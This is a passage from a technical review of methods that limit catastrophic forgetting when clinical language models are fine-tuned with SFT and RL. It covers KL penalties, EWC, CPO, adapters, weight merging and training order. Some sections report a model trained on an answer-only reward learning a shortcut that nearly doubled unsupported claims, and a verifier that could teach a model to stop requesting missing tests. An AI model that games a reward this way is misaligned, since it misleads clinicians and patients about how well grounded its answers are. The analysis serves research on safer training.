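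CoKL itself drops most of the forward divergence. If $Z_0$ and $Z$ are the starting and current probabilities of answering correctly, and the signs + and − mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers, the whole divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z_0\|Z)+Z_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0^{+}\|\pi^{+})+(1-Z_0)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0^{-}\|\pi^{-})$$

The first term compares the overall chances of being right and wrong. CoKL penalises only changes among the correct answers, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0^{+}\|\pi^{+})$, so the model can become more accurate without being penalised. Models trained with CoKL kept slightly more mathematical ability (72, 75 and 46) than those trained with forward KL at all three sizes, and they learned chat better.

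That design could be dangerous in a clinical model. If the verifier scores a request for a missing test as incorrect, RL can train the model to stop making such requests without any penalty from CoKL. The verifier would have to score the request as correct when asking for the test is the right answer.

### Limits on each step

Clipping limits each update but not how far the model can move from the starting model over many updates. Once an answer's probability passes the limit, the answer contributes no gradient, but clipping does not pull the probability back. Updates from other questions can push it further because they change the same weights.

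The limit is proportional to a token's current probability, so rare tokens can gain only a little before clipping starts. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. In HuatuoGPT-3, Chen and colleagues therefore set the limit at 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases, as in DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO. These increases compound, so 19 rounds of sampling and updating at the upper limit could still take a token from 1% to over 90%, and their full models trained for about 600 steps.

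A trust region restricts the whole distribution instead of single tokens, by keeping each update within a fixed KL divergence of the current policy. The region moves with the policy, so again there is no limit on the total change from the starting model. The total divergence can also exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual steps, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Ten steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, can end at a divergence of about 1, even though their divergences sum to only 0.1.

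Resetting the reference weakens a KL penalty. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't hold back further learning. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after $n$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{nr/\beta}$, the same as after a single round with the coefficient $\beta/n$. With $\beta=1$, the correct answer that started at a probability of 0.2 reaches 0.40 after one round, 0.65 after two and 0.83 after three. After ten rounds it is above 0.999, as it would be with $\beta=0.1$ and no resets.

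Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, make the case for a moving reference in supervised training. When the new task requires answers far from the original model's, they argue, the penalty and the task pull in opposite directions, which slows learning or makes it unstable. Their method first trains an ordinary SFT model. It then starts again from the original model and repeatedly trains it towards a mixture of its current predictions $p_t$ and the SFT model's:

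$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,p_t+\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{SFT}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\|p_t)\le\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{SFT}}\|p_t)$$

The inequality bounds each step, but if the model matched every mixture exactly, its predictions would converge to the SFT model's. With $\alpha=0.1$, they would be 65% of the way after 10 rounds and 99% after 44.

In experiments on synthetic school mathematics and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, ordinary SFT reduced performance on earlier abilities by over 53%, while the new method reduced it by under 5%. The bound on each step can't explain this difference by itself, since the exact version of the method ends at the same model as SFT. Training may have stopped before reaching that model. The two models may also have given the same answers to the training questions but different answers to others.

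### Stopping at a KL budget

A developer can also decide in advance how far the model may diverge from the starting model. They can measure the divergence at each checkpoint and stop training when it reaches that limit, or adjust $\beta$ until the divergence settles near it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes the second approach, choosing $\beta$ to reach a divergence that preserves the model's helpfulness score and keeps its entropy roughly constant.

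The right limit on divergence from the starting model depends on how unlikely the correct answer was at the start. Making an answer certain requires a reverse KL divergence of at least $-\log q$, where $q$ is its starting probability. This is 1.6 for an answer that starts at 20% and 4.6 for one that starts at 1%. With a limit of 0.5, the answer that starts at 20% could reach only 66%. A limit on the average divergence also doesn't control how the divergence is spread across questions. With an average of 0.1 over 100 questions, the model could leave 95 unchanged and diverge by 2 on each of the other five.

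A larger budget is sometimes safer. *Robust Policy Optimization* trained models for safety in a way meant to survive later fine-tuning. Among the budgets it tried below a set threshold, the larger ones left the models with higher safety scores after that fine-tuning, because too tight a limit had made the safety training less effective. If a clinical model's starting version rarely asks for missing information, keeping the model close to that version would likewise preserve the fault.

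### Measuring distance on the wrong questions

The main objection to the ordinary penalty is that it measures distance on questions from the new task, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) lists perception, instruction following and safety among the abilities a model needs to retain, and a training set of diagnostic questions may test none of them.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model acts only on answers that enter an update. *C-GRPO* (2026), which describes a method that gives hard questions more computation, argues that the penalty applies "uniformly across all queries" and so limits the total drift. But the method removes easy questions from the update when all the sampled answers are right, so the penalty doesn't act on them. Updates on the remaining questions can still change how the model answers the easy ones.

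In the earlier two-weight example, two pairs of weights gave the new answer a probability of 0.95. The pair that training reached reduced the old answer's probability to 0.38, while the other kept it at 0.88. Both pairs have the same divergence on the new question, 1.83, so the penalty can't favour the one that preserves the old answer. It only determines how far training goes along the same path.

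| $\beta$ | Correct answer to the new question | Correct answer to the old question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

In this model, the penalty protects the old answer only by preventing the new one from being learned, and stopping training early would do the same. A real network has many more weights, and a penalty on one question may also protect the answers to similar ones. Luo and colleagues accept that distance from the starting model on new questions can approximate distance on old ones when the two sets are similar enough. That could be useful in medicine, since the greatest losses in SFT experiments were on nearby topics. There is less reason to expect the penalty to protect abilities that aren't needed for the training questions.

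Luo and colleagues derive what a penalty on prior tasks would guarantee. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model before the new training, $\pi$ the model after it, and $\eta$ the average reward on a prior task. Then

$$\big|\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})-\eta(\pi)\big|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar D$ is the average per-token $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\|\pi)$ over answers the old model writes to questions from the prior task.

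The proof has three steps. The expected reward can't change by more than $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ for whole answers. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, or $H\bar D$. Pinsker's inequality also holds with the two models swapped, so the argument depends more on the choice of questions than on the direction of KL.

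The guarantee is loose for long answers. If $H=500$, rewards range from 0 to 1, and the divergence is only 0.0001 per token, the bound allows a loss of $\sqrt{250\times0.0001}$, or about 0.16. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.0000004 per token. At 0.004 per token, the bound reaches 1, which is the largest possible loss anyway.

The bound is loose mostly because answers are long. In the earlier example of a single choice between a diagnosis and a test, the probability of asking for the test fell by 0.40, and the bound was 0.51. In a long answer, much of the divergence may come from harmless changes of wording, but the bound must hold even if all of it affects the reward. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how much a model will forget.

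Computing the penalty on prior tasks requires questions from those tasks but not reference answers, because the old model supplies the probabilities. The Baichuan-M2 team applied a similar penalty to general and mathematical text before RL began. Luo and colleagues note that privacy and efficiency concerns often rule out keeping old data, and they instead penalize changes to selected weights, a method covered in the next section.

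### GRPO with and without the penalty

Luo and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty ($\beta=0.04$) on their sequence of five image tasks, which starts with medical questions. The table covers their models with 2 and 4 billion weights, because they report no penalised run for the 8-billion-weight model.

| | 2B, no penalty | 2B, penalty | 4B, no penalty | 4B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
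| Mean accuracy just after each task | 55.9 | 48.8 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Mean accuracy at the end | 44.3 | 42.3 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| Average loss on the first four tasks | 14.5 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Navigation at the end | 17.1 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Medical questions at the end | 52.3 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 58.2 |

They conclude that the penalty limits new learning without reliably improving final accuracy. The final accuracy figures support this, since the penalty helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. But their stronger claim, that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting, doesn't fit the third row, where the average loss fell by about 40% at both sizes. In the smaller model, this was partly because it had learned less to begin with, reaching only 25.9% on navigation with the penalty, compared with 54.8% without it.

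Navigation also accounts for most of the difference between the two model sizes' results. On the other four tasks, the smaller model's mean final accuracy was 51.8 with the penalty and 51.1 without it, and the larger model's was 57.0 with it and 56.8 without it. These final scores alone give a developer little reason to choose either setting.

Other experiments mostly found that the penalty had a small effect on retention. Lai and colleagues removed it from GRPO in their seven-task sequence, which includes pathology questions. Final average accuracy did not fall, but training became much less stable in the later tasks. In image classification, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports forgetting of 22.9 points without the penalty and 20.0 with it. This difference is smaller than the variation reported for each figure, which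 is more than 4 points.

A stronger penalty can also make training less stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared $\beta=0.001$ with 0.04. At the higher value, the model wrote very long and often meaningless answers for about 200 training steps. It also scored about 2 points lower on classification and on questions about images.

In *Where to Look* (2026), a model has to move through a scene to reach a given viewpoint. A tighter penalty helped the model keep more of what it had learned in SFT, but did not prevent substantial losses. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time after SFT. Single-turn GRPO then lowered this to 15.0% with the tighter penalty ($\beta=0.05$) and to 9.4% with the looser one ($\beta=0.01$). A measure of badly judged stopping rose from 2.4% to 10.9% and 23.5%, respectively.

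### Penalties in medical training

Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-3 without a penalty, as some other clinical developers do. Following DAPO, they used neither a KL term in the loss nor a KL deduction from the reward. In one of their comparisons, SFT followed by RL scored 48.8 on an instruction-following test, while SFT alone scored 55.3. Training without a penalty may have contributed to the lower score, but they report no matching run with a penalty.

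Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the KL penalty, alongside clipping, in *MedCEG*. They trained a model on written clinical reasoning, then used GRPO to reward reasoning that covered the key evidence and linked it correctly. Scores on all six medical benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 4.5 points during RL, which rules out a large general loss of medical knowledge. However, the reward could explain this just as well as the penalty could, and the benchmarks don't test whether the model still recognises when it lacks information.

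In MedAgent-R1, Chen and colleagues penalised distance from the SFT policy, which had already learned to support its claims with sources. They list a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and clipping at 0.2. The objection about the wrong questions is weaker here, because the model was trained with RL on the same kinds of medical question that later revealed the damage. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of unsupported claims still nearly doubled.

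The penalty probably failed to prevent the shortcut because its coefficient was only 0.001. If a policy's typical answers became 22,000 times as likely as under the SFT model, its divergence would be about 10. With this coefficient, the penalty would be 0.01, or one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer, which is too small to offset the gain from a shortcut that often earns the full reward. Unsupported claims fell only when the reward required support for them, so in this case the choice of reward did far more for safe behaviour than staying close to a well-behaved reference.

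There is little direct medical evidence on how the coefficient affects retention. The nearest comparison comes from Luo and colleagues' smaller model, which learned the medical questions in MedBookVQA before training on four other subjects. It scored 48.1% on the medical questions before any training.

| After training on | No penalty | $\beta=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | 63.8 | 58.7 |
| Navigation | 59.1 | 57.2 |
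| Mathematics | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 57.9 | 56.9 |
| Financial charts | 52.3 | 54.2 |

The penalised model learned less medicine than the unpenalised one but also forgot less, losing 4.6 points compared with 11.6. It finished about 2 points ahead, or about 11 questions out of 589, which could be due to chance. In the 4-billion-weight model, the version without the penalty finished ahead by a similar margin. The comparison included only one nonzero value of $\beta$, and the later subjects were unrelated to medicine. Developers therefore can't use it to choose a $\beta$ that would preserve the model's knowledge of one drug while it learns about another, or that would keep the model asking for a missing blood test.

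## Protecting the weights that hold earlier knowledge

A KL penalty on the new questions can't distinguish between two sets of weights that give the same answers to those questions, even if only one set keeps the old answers. A penalty on the weights themselves can favour that set, and it needs no old questions during the new training. But the developer first has to find out which weights the old answers depend on.

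### Elastic weight consolidation

By the bound that Luo and colleagues derived, a model can't lose much performance on a prior task while its answers there stay close to the old ones. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on questions from that task, $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ the weights before the new training, and $\Delta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ the change since then. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives

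$$K(\theta)\approx K(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})+\nabla K(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

At $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ the two models are identical, so $K$ is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so this is the minimum of $K$ and the gradient is also zero. Only the last term remains, and its matrix $F$ is the Fisher information.

For a model with 4 billion weights, $F$ would have $1.6\times10^{19}$ entries. The usual shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight:

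$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $x$ is an old question with the answer so far, and $a$ is the next token, sampled from the old model. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would noticeably change the old answers. Adding the resulting penalty to the loss on the new task gives

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{old},i})^2$$

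Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced this method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They derived the formula differently, by treating the old data as evidence about the weights. They approximated the resulting probability distribution with a bell curve around the old values, narrow for the weights that matter most.

In the two-weight model used earlier, the old answer depends only on $w_2$, and the new answer depends on $w_1+w_2$. The Fisher information for the old question is therefore 0 for $w_1$ and 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, for $w_2$. The table shows the weights after small training steps have raised the probability of the new answer to 0.95.

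| Penalty | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Probability of the correct old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| None | −2.47 | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| Equal on both weights | −2.47 | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | −4.3 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | −4.9 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

With a strong EWC penalty, training changes almost only $w_1$, and the model keeps the old answer. An equal penalty on both weights doesn't change the path they follow and can only stop training sooner. If the equal penalty's coefficient is above about 0.02, the new answer never reaches 0.95.

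Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network that learned several versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the first version but prevented the network from learning the second properly, while EWC allowed it to retain the first and learn the second. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

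The original paper also tested EWC in RL, on sets of ten Atari games, where a score of 1 per game meant human level. Without EWC, the agent's total score stayed below 1 out of 10, but with EWC it learned to play several games. EWC was one of several aids, since the agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term memory of recent play.

EWC has three weaknesses that matter for a clinical language model. The first is that its expansion is accurate only for small weight changes. If $w_2$ falls by 0.5, the true divergence on the old question is 0.015 and the formula gives 0.013. If $w_2$ falls by 2.47, the true divergence is 0.53 and the formula gives only 0.32.

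Keeping only the diagonal can also penalise harmless changes. If the old answer depended only on $w_1-w_2$, lowering both weights equally would leave it unchanged. The full matrix would give this change a penalty of zero, but the diagonal version would penalise it because it treats each weight as important separately.

The last weakness of EWC is the extra computation and memory it needs. It has to run old questions through the model to estimate $F$, then store a value for every weight along with a copy of the old weights. This is manageable for smaller imaging networks, and *SynSAM*, a model that outlines the zones of the prostate on scans, uses the EWC penalty. Luo and colleagues argue that these demands make EWC hard to use in the distributed training of large models.

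### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues therefore propose a way to choose the weights that requires less computation. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), assumes that the weights that changed most while the model learned a task matter most for that task.

1. The protected set $S$ starts empty, and the model trains on the first task by ordinary RL.
2. After each task, the algorithm compares the weights with their values before that task. In every weight matrix, it adds the fraction $p$ that moved furthest to $S$.
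3. During the next task, it penalises any movement of the protected weights away from their values at the end of the previous task.

The loss for task $i$ is

$$L_i(\theta)=L_i^{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\big|\theta_k-\theta_k^{(i-1)}\big|$$

where $|S|$ is the number of protected weights. The researchers used GSPO as the underlying RL method, with $\lambda=100$. They set $p$ to 2.5% for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights and to 10% for the 2-billion-weight model.

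Their argument for using movement is that each policy-gradient update multiplies an answer's advantage by the same derivative that appears, squared, in the Fisher information. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{movement of weight } i)^2\big]=\eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_i\,F_i$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the mean squared advantage and $C_i$ depends on how consistently the reward pushes the weight in one direction. If $C_i$ is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement matches ranking them by Fisher information.

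However, the experiments used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. This optimiser divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which removes much of the link between a weight's sensitivity and how far it moves. The case for CPO therefore rests more on its results than on the derivation.

Those results come from MRCL, the sequence of five image tasks that begins with medical questions from MedBookVQA. The table gives accuracy after the last task.

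| Weights | Mean of five tasks, GSPO | Mean of five tasks, CPO | Medical questions, GSPO | Medical questions, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 49.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 59.8 |
| 4 billion | 55.9 | 67.3 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
| 8 billion | 55.6 | 67.5 | 61.1 | 71.8 |

At the two larger sizes, models trained with CPO finished within about half a point of the medical scores that GSPO models had reached just after medical training. Protecting the weights reduced new learning only slightly, with the 4B model's mean accuracy just after each task at 69.7 with CPO and 70.1 with GSPO. More than half of CPO's lead in final mean accuracy at that size came from navigation, where CPO finished at 73.7 and GSPO at 43.2. The smallest model benefited much less from CPO and finished at only 23.7 on navigation.

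The researchers tested two variations of the method on the 4B model. When they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, final mean accuracy was 56.2, almost the same as with no protection, so the choice of weights was essential. When they kept the original choice of weights but penalised squared movement (an L2 penalty) instead of absolute movement (L1), accuracy was 57.4.

The two penalties treat small movements differently. Suppose the reward pushes a protected weight with a constant gradient $g$. Under an L1 penalty of strength $c$, the weight stays where it is unless $g$ exceeds $c$. Under an L2 penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\Delta^2$, it settles at $\Delta=g/c$, so even a weak push moves it a little. The researchers observed small movements across many protected weights with L2, and these can add up to forgetting. But they report only one strength for the L2 penalty, so a better-tuned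 version might do better. They also include no version that selects weights by Fisher information, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy is lost by using the ranking that needs less computation.

### What CPO leaves unprotected

Because the protected set starts empty, CPO is identical to GSPO during the first task. After that task, the 2B model scored 68.25 on the medical questions under both methods. If a hospital gave a finished medical model one round of RL, CPO would not protect anything the model had already learned, such as drug interactions from pretraining or a habit of asking for missing tests from SFT.

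Later rounds protect the weights that changed most during recorded tasks, but older knowledge may depend on weights that never needed to change. On RealworldQA, a test of spatial understanding in everyday photographs, the 4B model scored 68.2 before any of this training, 59.9 after GSPO and 49.4 after CPO. Its average over 11 outside benchmarks still rose from 59.5 to 64.3 with CPO, and the largest gains were in mathematics, one of the training tasks. The 2B model's average barely changed, but its accuracy at counting objects fell from 83.3 to 65.4.

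Before RL begins, a developer could rank the weights by how far each moved during the SFT stage that taught a safe habit, then protect the share that moved most. Luo and colleagues did not test this. It could work less well than protecting weights between RL tasks, because SFT usually changes far more of the network than RL does.

The set of protected weights also grows with each task. At 2.5% per task, it could cover a tenth of the network after four tasks, leaving less room for later ones. It also protects outdated knowledge as firmly as current knowledge, so a model might be slow to adopt a revised dose for a drug it learned about in an earlier round.

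### Adapters, frozen layers and routed experts

The simplest way to protect a weight is to freeze it, which has the same effect as an infinitely strong penalty on changing it. In the two-weight model, freezing $w_2$ keeps the probability of the correct old answer at 0.88. Freezing $w_1$ instead forces $w_2$ down to −2.94, and the probability drops to 0.05, compared with 0.38 when neither weight is frozen. A developer who freezes whole layers without knowing what they do could make forgetting worse.

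Low-rank adapters (LoRA), mentioned earlier, add a small trainable correction to each frozen matrix:

$$W=W_0+s\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it changes the output for every question, old or new, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee unchanged answers.

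The limited size of the change often helps in practice. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the model's general ability as its average score on four tests covering knowledge in English and Chinese, mathematics and programming.

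| Supervised training on RTE | General ability | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 81.9 |
| All weights | 14.0 | 89.0 |
| All weights, L1 penalty | 56.2 | 84.3 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| WiSE-FT (averages old and new weights) | 43.3 | 88.9 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 62.4 | 89.7 |

LoRA preserved general ability and learned slightly less of the new task than full training did. The collapse under full training probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost. The model scored zero in programming and about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, which could happen if it had merely stopped answering in the required form.

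A single adapter protects earlier knowledge much less when training continues on a second task. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen vision-language model on eye images from Harvard-FairVLMed and then on pathology images from PathVQA. With standard LoRA, the model lost over half of its original accuracy on the eye images. Freezing the base weights did not prevent this, presumably because the pathology training overwrote the adapter that held the new knowledge about eyes.

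Routed experts address this problem by giving each matrix several adapters and a router that chooses among them. For an input $x$, the output is

$$y=W_0x+\sum_{i\in \mathrm{top}\,k}R_i(x)\,s\,B_iA_i\,x$$

The router scores every expert, keeps the $k$ with the highest scores and weights their corrections by $R_i(x)$. Training updates only those experts. If pathology images go to experts that the eye images don't use, the experts used for eye images don't change. An ordinary version of this design lost over 20% of its accuracy on the eye images. Manzari and colleagues' model, MedQwen, lost about 5% after 15 passes through the pathology data.

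MedQwen starts each expert from a different part of the original weight matrix, so the experts begin with distinct roles. Eye and pathology images look very different, though, so they should be easy to route to separate experts. Two kinds of eye scan might well activate the same experts, and training on one could then overwrite what the model had learned about the other. The router also keeps learning and may start sending old inputs to the wrong experts. The experiment used supervised training, so it doesn't show how routing behaves under RL.

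For RL, the best evidence on which weights to adapt comes from general models. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied principal weights, those most closely aligned with the strongest directions of a weight matrix. Training went worst, and the model drifted further from its starting point, when RL could update only these weights. Restricting updates to small, non-principal weights kept training close to that of the full model. PiSSA, a kind of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions, gave no clear benefit over ordinary LoRA under RL and often collapsed early at higher learning rates. SFT results may therefore be a poor guide to designing adapters for RL.

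### Merging old and new weights

A developer can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with those of another model that has the same architecture. Linear merging computes

$$\theta_m=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$$

In the two-weight example, the old weights are (0, 2) and the trained ones are (−2.47, −0.47). With $\alpha=0.5$, the average is (−1.24, 0.76).

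| | Correct answer to the new question | Correct answer to the old question |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Trained weights | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Only the merged model prefers the right answer to both questions. But the average lies on the path that training took, so stopping training halfway would have given the same model. Merging can do better than early stopping when the two models learned different things on separate paths.

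Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida tested this in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*. They built their clinical model, GatorTronLlama, by further pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. They merged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general version that Meta trained to follow instructions.

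They tried linear merging and spherical interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc still has length 1. SLERP therefore avoids shrinking the weights. In the table, $t$ is the position along the arc, from 0 for the clinical model to 1 for the general one.

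| Model | Medical knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 69.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| SLERP, $t=0.7$ | 69.7 | 51.7 |

The merged model kept 98% of the general model's score for following instructions and scored slightly higher than both parent models on medical knowledge, reaching 70.4 at $t=0.4$. Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes on one processor, compared with over 18 hours to fine-tune the clinical model on about 410,000 instructions.

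The $t=0.4$ model was also a good starting point for SFT on clinical writing. After SFT it had the highest automatic scores on all five tasks, which included hospital course summaries and lists of patients' active problems. On chest X-ray summaries, it needed 64 examples to match what the clinical model achieved with 256.

These results show that merging can combine abilities, but they are weaker evidence that it reverses forgetting. Lyu and colleagues built GatorTronLlama from the base version of Llama, which lacked the other parent's instruction training, so much of what the merge supplied was new to the clinical model. The gain in medical knowledge is small, and the researchers chose the best of many merges using the same benchmarks they used to report that gain. They did not measure factual errors or clinical safety. Their clinical training used continued pretraining and SFT, so it is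 still untested whether merging would restore a behavior that RL had removed.

Averaging with the starting model can also fail. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, WiSE-FT recovered part of the general ability lost in training on RTE. After training on WikiQA, a question-answering set, it raised the score only from 12.4 to 12.6, compared with 62.0 for the original model.

Their own method, forgetting-aware pruning, returns selected weights to their original values and leaves the rest as trained. For a weight with original value $W$ and change $\Delta W$, the score is

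$$S=|\Delta W|-\overline{|W|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|}=|\Delta W|\left(1-\frac{\overline{|W|}}{|W|}\right)$$

where $\overline{|W|}$ is the average size of the original weights in that matrix. The method keeps the changes with the highest scores. A change of 0.001 scores 0.0006 in a weight of 0.05 if the average is 0.02, but −0.001 in a weight of 0.01. The method therefore tends to undo changes to small weights, on the reasoning that a large relative change is more likely to disrupt old knowledge.

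This rule worked well after SFT, but it could be a poor choice after RL. Zhu and colleagues found that RL can do most of its learning through small weights, so resetting them might erase the new skill.

### Whether weight change predicts forgetting

All these methods assume that smaller weight changes cause less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found only a loose connection between weight change and forgetting in the toy task described earlier. The table compares forward KL with three measures of weight change.

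| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight changes | 0.58 |

Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The weak performance of the Fisher-weighted measure counts most against EWC, because that measure is essentially the EWC penalty, computed with inputs from the old task. One possible reason is that the expansion behind it holds only for small changes, and many of the runs may have changed the weights too much.

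Researchers also dispute how many weights RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that at least 68.5% of weights were the same before and after RL in every model it examined. This suggested that RL causes milder forgetting simply because it leaves most weights unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight changes only once its updates add up to about 0.00006. At an RL learning rate of 0.000003, this takes roughly 20 steps in the same direction. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

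Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding hides small updates, but argue that it isn't the whole explanation. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. They also compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines where RL makes its larger changes.

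*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reconciles much of this. RL becomes unstable at high learning rates. In the paper's experiments, this happened to GRPO above about 0.000005. Developers therefore use low rates, which make most updates too small to change weights stored in bfloat16. The high count of unchanged weights is partly a result of how people run RL, so it doesn't show that RL spares the weights that hold old knowledge.

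CPO's success is compatible with these findings because it depends on which weights move, while an L1 total measures only how much they move overall. In the two-weight example, unprotected training and strong EWC both change the weights by a total of 4.94, but the probability of the correct old answer falls to 0.38 with unprotected training and stays at 0.88 with EWC, so the total can't predict forgetting. CPO's random-mask result fits this explanation, since penalising an equally large set of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

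Luo and colleagues also found that the models' answers to questions from earlier tasks diverged much less with CPO than with GSPO. Protecting weights probably worked because it preserved those answers. Counting protected or unchanged weights in a clinical model is therefore a poor substitute for testing its answers to earlier questions. None of the later tasks in the CPO tests was medical, so the tests did not cover the hardest medical case, in which a model learns a second medical task. That task might need many of the same weights, and the penalty would then either limit learning of the new task or fail to protect earlier knowledge.

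## Ordering the training stages and replaying earlier material

Penalties on answers or weights limit how much training changes a model. Developers can also prevent some forgetting by choosing what the model trains on and in what order. They can skip a stage that causes forgetting, or mix earlier material into later stages, which is called replay.

### Three routes into medicine

Developers usually run SFT first and then RL. RL alone avoids the forgetting that SFT causes, but it has little to reinforce if the model rarely produces a good clinical answer. Developers can instead use RL throughout and temporarily give the model answers from a stronger teacher model.

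Chen and colleagues compared these routes while developing HuatuoGPT-3. Each route started from Qwen3-8B-Base and used the same 20,000 medical tasks. Half were multiple-choice exam questions with a verifiable reward. The other half were open tasks that GPT-5 Chat created from published case reports, each with a rubric of up to eight points. They call their method for RL with temporary teacher answers One-stage Policy Optimization (OnePO). In the table, GPT-5 Chat is the teacher, HealthBench scores open answers, and the other three tests are multiple-choice.

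| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro (medical) | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| SFT alone | 30.4 | 49.7 | 72.5 | 21.7 |
| RL alone | 59.8 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| SFT then RL | 63.6 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 21.5 |
| OnePO | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

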